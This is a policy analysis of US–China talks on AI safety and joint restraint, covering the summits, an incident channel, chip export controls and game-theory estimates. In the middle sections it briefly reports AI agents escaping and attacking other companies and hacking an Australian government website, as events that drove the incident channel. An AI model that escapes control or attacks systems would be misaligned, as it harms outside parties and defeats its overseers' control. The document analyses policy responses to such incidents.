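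The two governments also sent different kinds of officials. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the agencies that usually handle technical AI policy. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used talks on climate. Diplomats can do that without technical expertise, but they would need a lot of technical help to negotiate a compute cap.

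In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed on a limit to what AI may do. The agreement required little of them, since neither government had said it wanted to let AI launch its missiles. The statement didn't provide for inspections, and it left both countries free to use AI in related work, such as analyzing warnings of an attack.

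Still, China accepted this limit while refusing to negotiate over the size of its nuclear arsenal. It may be more willing to limit how it uses a technology than how much of that technology it can have, and joint restraint mostly requires the second kind of limit.

### The Beijing summit

The Trump administration showed little interest in AI safety talks at first, and the two governments argued mainly about chips. That changed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced afterward that he and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House was slower to publicize the agreement. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry, and Geopolitechs noted several days later that the White House still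 hadn't formally announced the dialogue.

Trump sounded undecided when Fox News asked him whether the two countries might agree on guardrails. He said he wanted some, but that it was hard to set them up "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. He also said the Chinese were ready to talk because they were well behind but had a very advanced AI industry.

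Keeping models away from terrorists is a much easier goal for the two governments to share than slowing AI development. Each government could protect its companies' models from theft and still let the companies keep building larger ones. But this goal could conflict with Chinese policy, which encourages companies to release models that anyone can download. After a company releases a model this way, neither government can control who gets it.

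Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the two sides still hadn't settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. China wanted technical discussions instead of political ones, which would be a change from Geneva. An agreement on compute would need technical discussions, though a government could also use them to avoid political commitments.

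Chinese and US teams discussed AI in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington and about 28 months after the Geneva talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the discussions took place during trade negotiations and calls them candid and constructive.

### The September texts

The White House and China's State Council each published a summary of what Trump and Xi had agreed in Washington, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The State Council used almost the same words but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both also announced a channel for communicating about incidents and promised another exchange, which the White House said would happen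 "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

Trump prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence", not only the AI far beyond human ability that the Future of Life Institute wants to ban. He wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry kept its own wording and said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference does little harm in a dialogue, but a treaty banning superintelligence would need a definition that both governments accepted.

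Neither summary mentions a limit on training, compute or automated AI R&D, though exchanging views could eventually lead to one. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has said the two sides might discuss AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons. He hasn't suggested discussing how fast either country should develop AI.

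The incident channel is the more practical of the two results, but officials have said very little about how it will work. Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel didn't exist yet when OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked other companies in July. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing if the same thing happened again, or how soon.

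A government may also keep quiet about an incident because a warning would reveal what its companies can build and how badly they had lost control of it. The Soviet government, for example, lied about the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk. The channel will probably work best when an incident has spread to the other country or soon will, because hiding it would then be difficult and dangerous.

Progress on older military risks suggests that working out the details could take a while. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. Their armed forces have since met in Washington and Shanghai. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that an agreement on preventing accidents between them was still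 unfinished in early December, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Officials know far less about AI accidents than about encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft, which have been meeting at sea for decades.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. This would go further than warning each other about accidents. If American and Chinese testers measured dangerous abilities the same way, their governments could later set a threshold that meant the same thing in both countries. Bessent also warned that the two governments should have "no illusions" about their differences.

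Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is broader than the Lima statement, because it would cover conventional weapons and cyberattacks as well as nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account is consistent with Bessent's but, unlike his, doesn't describe a rule. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes Xinhua's report alongside Bessent's remarks, and HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* describes the same passage in the official Chinese summary. Neither version quotes Xi as making a commitment about military operations.

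Even on his account, the rule is vague. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. A commander who spent an hour checking each target would clearly be "involved", but so might one who approved a thousand targets with a single click. Inspectors would struggle to tell the difference afterward, because a military could easily record a machine's decision as a human one.

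Bessent said the understanding was unrelated to the competition for AI supremacy. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and Daily Sabah, in *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, expected the leaders to work out details of the incident channel there. Trump and Xi did discuss AI, but their discussion may have either replaced a separate meeting of experts or come in addition to one. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for what both call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold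 military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Their next meeting was due in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The AI talks have been fairly resilient so far. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation, and China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. Xi still visited Washington two weeks later, and he met Trump in November despite the new chip controls. In 2024, by contrast, Beijing suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan. The AI talks may have been more resilient because they haven't yet required either side to give anything up.

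### What each government says about slowing down

Trump has repeatedly rejected a slowdown. On September 13, the day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Trump said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as the Associated Press reported. The next day he described calls for his administration to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. In Shenzhen he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, or anything else that would "control and stifle" it. He added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

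Bessent supports more cooperation than Trump's language suggests, but he hasn't proposed a slowdown either. He said in May that the government's job was to find the most innovation and the highest level of safety, and he praised American companies for their voluntary commitments.

Beijing's position is harder to interpret. Amodei had called for both a slower pace worldwide and continued restrictions on the chips China can buy. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded to his essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and saying that all parties should work together on AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, complained in an editorial that the essay was full of measures to contain China. In the remarks KPBS quotes, Guo criticizes the hostility toward China but doesn't address whether China would slow down if the United States did. News reports nevertheless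 often present these responses as China's answer to the call for a slowdown.

A Chinese official could have given Guo's response whether he favored mutual limits or wanted no limits at all, so it doesn't prove that Beijing would refuse joint restraint. However, Beijing could have used the occasion to propose a limit on both countries, and it didn't.

Xi has publicly called for more caution on AI than Trump has. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Earlier in the year, Xi had called for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems.

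This weakens the claim that China's leaders don't believe in the danger at all, but it is poor evidence that they would accept an agreement that required sacrifices from China. Xi takes little risk by asking for safeguards that Trump has already turned down. Rules that slowed both countries equally would also help China by keeping the Americans from getting further ahead, and other governments may give Xi credit for asking.

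A concrete offer would be more informative than another speech. Washington could propose, for example, that both countries make developers wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, and ask what evidence each side would need. If Beijing refused to discuss even that, critics of joint restraint would have a much stronger case. The White House has made no such offer in public, so nobody knows how Beijing would respond.

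### China's rules at home and its plans abroad

An agreement would also depend on whether Beijing could control its own companies, and it has some experience doing so. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to take responsibility for what their systems produce. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. In 2024, a national standards committee published a voluntary safety framework that lists loss of human control among the dangers of AI.

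However, the binding rules mainly cover content and services, and the 2023 measures exempt research that companies don't offer to the public. Those measures wouldn't apply if a Chinese laboratory let AI agents do most of its research, which is the kind of work Amodei most wants to slow. The rules show that Beijing can make companies report to it, but not that it is willing to hold back the most capable models. It would need new powers or new rules to enforce a compute cap.

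Security officials seem to want more. In September, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In Chinese usage, security risks could include political threats to the Communist Party as well as accidents, so this was not necessarily a call for the kind of safety rules Amodei has in mind.

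In its diplomacy, China has mostly proposed spreading AI more widely. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI development shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country" and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He encouraged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help poorer ones catch up. He later proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

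The government published an action plan at the same conference. Its eight areas include better access to data and computing power and more open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

These plans would be difficult to combine with a strict agreement. The MIRI draft would deny AI chips to countries that stayed outside it and stop developers from improving powerful models that are already public. Xi would have to tell the countries he has promised to help that they could no longer have the chips or improved models. A limit on only the largest training runs would conflict much less with his promises, since few of those countries could afford one.

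Beijing also wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, with rules based on broad consensus. American officials have been reluctant to endorse that. Beijing seems willing to pursue dialogue with Washington as well, although its position could in principle rule out a deal between two countries. Guo called that dialogue an "important pathway" for governing AI worldwide in the same remarks in which he asked for a leading UN role.

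### What scientists have agreed unofficially

Chinese and Western scientists have gone much further than their governments. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One is that AI shouldn't copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others cover seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, and deceiving its developers.

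The Western participants included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The Chinese participants included Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who has chaired a national committee of experts on AI governance. The red line on self-improvement is aimed at nearly the same danger as Amodei's speed limit. But its wording would allow researchers to approve each improvement, so a laboratory could obey it and still move very fast.

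Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have also been meeting since October 2019. These meetings are called Track 2 dialogues because the participants know policymakers but don't represent their governments. They continued through the years when officials from the two countries barely spoke to each other about AI. In August 2026, CISS, the Tsinghua center involved, published the report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

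Another CISS article finds signs that the leaders of AI laboratories in both countries are becoming more concerned. It quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the need for "urgent action" and cites Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, as part of a similar trend in China. A third argues that foreigners overlook how open China has been to dialogue on AI safety. Scholars at Tsinghua, a leading state university, have an interest in presenting China as reasonable, but they are also unlikely to promote a position that Beijing strongly opposes.

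These dialogues are good evidence that informed people in China understand the dangers much as their Western colleagues do, which counts against the view that the idea of dangerous AI would make no sense in Beijing. They are much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would sign. American scientists have endorsed the same red lines, yet Trump has shown no sign of adopting them.

### How much further the talks could go

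Experts disagree about how much to expect. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September result may be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow. The record since 2023 mostly supports him. The statements from three years of talks restrict only military uses, and nobody can check whether the two governments follow them. The American president has also called a slowdown a conspiracy.

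But McGuire's view is about present relations, which can change quickly. At the start of 2026, the two governments had no active dialogue on AI, and by November Trump and Xi had discussed it three times. Advocates of joint restraint could reasonably treat the September result as a starting point, but they would still have to explain what would persuade the two leaders to go beyond exchanging views and give something up.

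Experts at Brookings have argued for dialogue without negotiation. Officials would explain what worries them and how they test models, but wouldn't bargain over limits. This could make the talks more honest, because nobody would be trying to win a concession, and it would be harder for either side to make the talks conditional on resolving a dispute over chips or Taiwan. But the Geneva talks were also a dialogue without negotiation, and they achieved very little. Another attempt would probably need more technical experts and a narrower subject, such as how to contain an AI agent that has escaped.

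The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has argued for parallel safety work, in which each country would regulate its own developers for its own reasons and neither would have to trust the other. Both governments already want to protect models from theft and to stop terrorists from using them, and neither would lose much by acting first. The approach is less promising for measures that slow development, because a country that adopted one alone would fall behind. Those measures would require joint restraint, with each government's limits depending on the other's. Parallel work could still make joint restraint easier to reach, since two countries that already required similar tests would have less to negotiate.

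Others expect incidents to change both governments' interests. Events in 2026 give this some support. In May, Bessent described the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos model just before announcing that the two countries would discuss guardrails. The escape of AI agents that summer, including one group that hacked an Australian government website, then led heads of government to discuss loss of control. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned in Shenzhen that the lack of global rules posed an "enormous risk".

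But those incidents led to a communication channel, not limits, and Trump dismissed a slowdown within two months of the worst of them. In the earlier game theory example, a country has reason to hold back once it sees more than about a 13 percent chance that racing will end in catastrophe. An accident could raise a leader's estimate above that level, but only if he took it as a sign of what his own country's AI might do. Leaders may instead conclude that the other country is careless and that they need to stay ahead of it.

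An incident that crossed the border could also be mistaken for an attack. If American-made AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had sent them. A prompt warning through the incident channel might convince Chinese officials that the break-in was an accident, especially if the Americans could help them stop the agents. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on who sends the warning, who receives it and what technical information it must include.

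## Whether an American lead helps or hinders a deal

Washington tightened its controls on AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Some advocates of a democratic lead expect this kind of pressure to make an agreement more likely. They want the United States to get further ahead of China first, then use its lead to slow down safely or to bargain for limits on both countries. Many Chinese commentators see the same plan as a reason to refuse an agreement.

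### How a lead could help

Anthropic argues in its 2028 paper that the prospects for talks are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". Washington would close the routes by which Chinese laboratories get American chips and copy American models. With less compute, those laboratories would run fewer experiments and find fewer improvements to their algorithms, so the gap would keep growing. Other countries would buy American AI and join the coalition behind it, and Washington would gain leverage over Beijing on AI governance.

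Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a September essay quoted by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asks Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". If the controls stay in place whatever Beijing agrees to, they pressure China without giving it an incentive to cooperate.

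The Institute for Progress makes a more cautious version of this argument. Fist and colleagues want a longer lead because it would give Washington both leverage and more time to manage risks. If the talks failed, the United States would still have the extra time.

The two uses of a lead conflict, however, because each month that American developers pause shrinks the lead that Washington can bargain with. Anthropic's paper also doesn't say what limits Washington should ask for once it is far enough ahead, or what it should offer in return.

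### What a six-month lead buys

If American developers stop and China continues, the lead lasts for

L ÷ r

months, where L is the lead in months and r is China's speed as a fraction of the earlier American pace. A six-month lead lasts six months if China keeps up that pace (r = 1), and a year if China moves half as fast. If Washington wants to stay three months ahead, it can use only half of that time.

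Slowing down gains no more time for safety work than stopping. At half speed, American developers would stay ahead of a full-speed rival for a year, but they would make six months of progress in that year, so they would still gain only six months.

Estimates of the gap measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| At least several months (Anthropic, May 2026) | How far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones |
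| Rarely more than 6 to 12 months (Amodei) | The same gap |
| About six months (Scher and colleagues, 2025) | How long the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone |
| About 75 percent of engineering tasks at a fifth of the cost (Larridin) | How useful several Chinese models are for paid work |
| 4 percent in 2026 (cited by Anthropic) | Huawei's output of computing power compared with Nvidia's |
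| About 11 to 1 (cited by Anthropic) | American compute compared with that of China's AI sector, if Washington tightens its controls |

The American lead over China is far larger in compute than in models. Anthropic attributes this difference to smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and says Chinese laboratories also use American models as research tools. If this is right, Chinese progress would slow during an American pause, and a six-month lead could last longer than six months.

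But a lead in models can also disappear suddenly. If Chinese spies stole the parameters of the newest American model, China would have that model the same day, though it would have fewer chips than the United States to run it on. A pause would give spies more time to steal the model while it was still the newest.

Models that anyone can download also help developers catch up. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, are based on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. An American pause would therefore shrink the American lead over developers in other countries too, though Anthropic says Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models private.

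### The fear of staying behind

An equal slowdown in both countries would preserve the gap between them. If both stopped today, a Chinese laboratory six months behind would stay six months behind until work resumed. If both slowed to half speed, the laboratory would need a year instead of six months to reach today's American level.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan in similar terms, accusing him of wanting to strangle Chinese AI and widen the gap before negotiating a slowdown, according to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU. de usar un “manual de Guerra* (2026). Global Times is right about the order of his plan, but treats his safety concerns as a cover for containing China. It also argued that excluding China would "significantly increase" the risk of losing control of AI, NDTV reported.

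Other Chinese commentators distrust both sides of the American debate. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts say that Americans who want to slow AI and those who don't are both trying to contain China. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could also be a way to contain China.

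In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, takes this objection seriously and compares it with China's apparent effort to match the American and Russian nuclear arsenals before it will negotiate limits on its own arsenal. This commentary is fairly good evidence of how Beijing would argue against an American proposal, but weaker evidence of what it would accept in private, since a government that intended to bargain might say the same things in public.

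Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) focuses more on motives. It argues that Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic's business and fit American strategy. For example, compulsory tests for large models would burden smaller developers more than Anthropic, which already does such testing. It also points out that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States. These arguments help explain why Chinese scholars might distrust limits that Anthropic recommends, but they don't show that limits would keep China behind.

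Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, argued in The Cairo Review in 2025 that American controls had blocked progress on global AI safety rules, which can't work without China. He expected the controls to keep blocking it. Since then, Washington and Beijing have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel despite the controls, which counts against the strongest form of his argument. He may still be right about limits on development, since the two countries haven't agreed to any.

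The Toda Peace Institute objects to democracies writing AI rules without China. A closed coalition couldn't inspect AI development outside its members' territory, and countries that didn't help write the rules would have less reason to follow them. The United States could meet this objection without giving up its lead by negotiating the rules with China.

An agreement could let China catch up. Under a common ceiling, such as MIRI's compute cap, Chinese developers could continue until they reached the same limit as American ones. But the more an agreement allows this, the less it appeals to Americans who want to stay ahead.

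A country will sometimes accept an unequal limit, as Japan did in the naval treaty of 1922. Many Japanese naval officers resented it, and Japan's demand for equality eventually helped end the system. But the limits had been useful for over a decade by then, and an unequal AI agreement might also be useful for a while.

### How a lead changes the terms

The invented payoffs from the earlier example show how a lead could both help and hinder a deal. Mutual restraint is worth 6 to each country, winning the race 10, losing it 0, and a catastrophe −20. Suppose racing carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If the two countries are level, racing is worth 3.75 to each. If the United States would win nine times in ten, racing is worth 7.55 to the United States and −0.05 to China.

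China would then have much more to gain from an equal agreement, as Anthropic expects, but the United States would do better by racing. Both would prefer an unequal agreement, worth 8 to the United States and 4 to China, to racing, but this is the kind of agreement Chinese commentators fear.

The unequal agreement would also be harder to enforce. If a country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, China could gain 4.5 by secretly breaking the unequal agreement, but only 2.5 by breaking the equal one. If both countries return to racing once cheating is discovered, inspectors would need a 53 percent chance of catching China to deter it, compared with 29 percent under the equal agreement. The United States could get better terms by building a lead, but it would also need better inspections to enforce them.

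### The November chip restrictions

The Commerce Department's rule of November 16 is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in other countries. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed. They also need a license for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centers already over the limit have 90 days to get a license.

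The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the chip speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take more than a century to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A Chinese company could still rent smaller clusters in unlinked data centers to run models.

The rule could reduce China's computing power considerably. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Losing a quarter would make work that needed all of China's compute take a third longer. The effect will depend on enforcement and on how many licenses Washington grants.

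Washington still allows some direct chip sales to China. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best one China could buy under license. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips. If he's right, Washington couldn't get much in return for offering more H200s.

Export controls also give Washington little to bargain with if Beijing doubts that they would ever be lifted. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that senators have proposed letting Congress review licenses for selling advanced chips to China. That could make it harder for a president to promise chips as part of a deal.

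### Trading chips for verification

Triolo comes closest to proposing such a trade. In The Cairo Review, he suggests that the two countries discuss AI development and build confidence through steps such as easing controls on chips used for inference. He doesn't ask for inspections in exchange. Easing those controls is also riskier now than it was in 2025, because developers can use inference chips to run AI agents that do research.

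Others want to negotiate the subjects separately. Kimmel thinks export controls should stay in economic talks, and the commentary in The Korea Times opposes any package deal because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". Separate talks would be less likely to collapse over a trade dispute, but Washington would then have less to offer China in exchange for accepting limits.

Some concessions would be permanent. Suppose Washington sold China 100,000 H200s in exchange for inspections, and Beijing expelled the inspectors a year later. China would keep the chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about nine and a half months. Selling chipmaking machines would be riskier still, because China could use them to make more chips for years. China couldn't reverse its own concession either, because American officials would remember where its data centers were and what they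 had learned inside.

Rented computing power would be easier to withdraw. Washington could license offshore data centers to serve Chinese companies that accepted monitoring, and cancel the licenses if the companies stopped cooperating. China would keep any models it had trained by then but lose access to the chips. It might reasonably hesitate to depend on a service that Washington could cut off for an unrelated reason.

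Negotiators could also trade in small steps, with each sale of chips following a successful inspection. Neither side would then lose much if the other stopped. But even this would be ambitious for the current talks. When Kimmel asked experts who had taken part in official US–China dialogues to rate 12 possible AI topics, they gave only two a better than even chance of progress. These were nuclear risk and using AI to fix weaknesses in open-source software.

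### What would show which side is right

The two theories predict different Chinese behavior:

| If this happens | Lead as leverage | Fear of staying behind |
|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens controls | Beijing makes better offers | Beijing's offers harden |
| The gap narrows | Beijing loses interest in limits | Beijing becomes more willing to discuss limits |
| Washington offers to ease controls | Beijing has less reason to concede | Beijing offers more in return |

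An offer should count only if it includes a significant concession, such as a limit on training or access for inspectors. By that standard, November's events don't settle the question. The day after Washington announced the new rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

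Beijing had reasons to be friendly besides the pressure, though an advocate of a lead could say that the pressure worked. In the same report, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to prevent further export controls and sees Trump as its best hope. China's promise of cooperation didn't include a limit on AI development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. If neither leader was considering limits, the talks couldn't show whether pressure makes Beijing more willing to accept them.

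The Cold War partly supports the idea that a country prefers to negotiate once it has caught up. The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles when the freeze talks of 1964 failed, but had caught up in numbers by the time it signed SALT I. Verification had also become easier by then, so catching up may not have been the main reason for the agreement.

Washington could learn more about why Beijing resists a deal by asking it to discuss two versions, one that stopped both countries where they are and another that let China continue up to a common ceiling. If Beijing showed interest only in the ceiling, fear of staying behind would be a good explanation for its resistance. If it refused both, the problem would more likely be inspections, distrust of Washington or a belief that AI isn't dangerous enough to limit.
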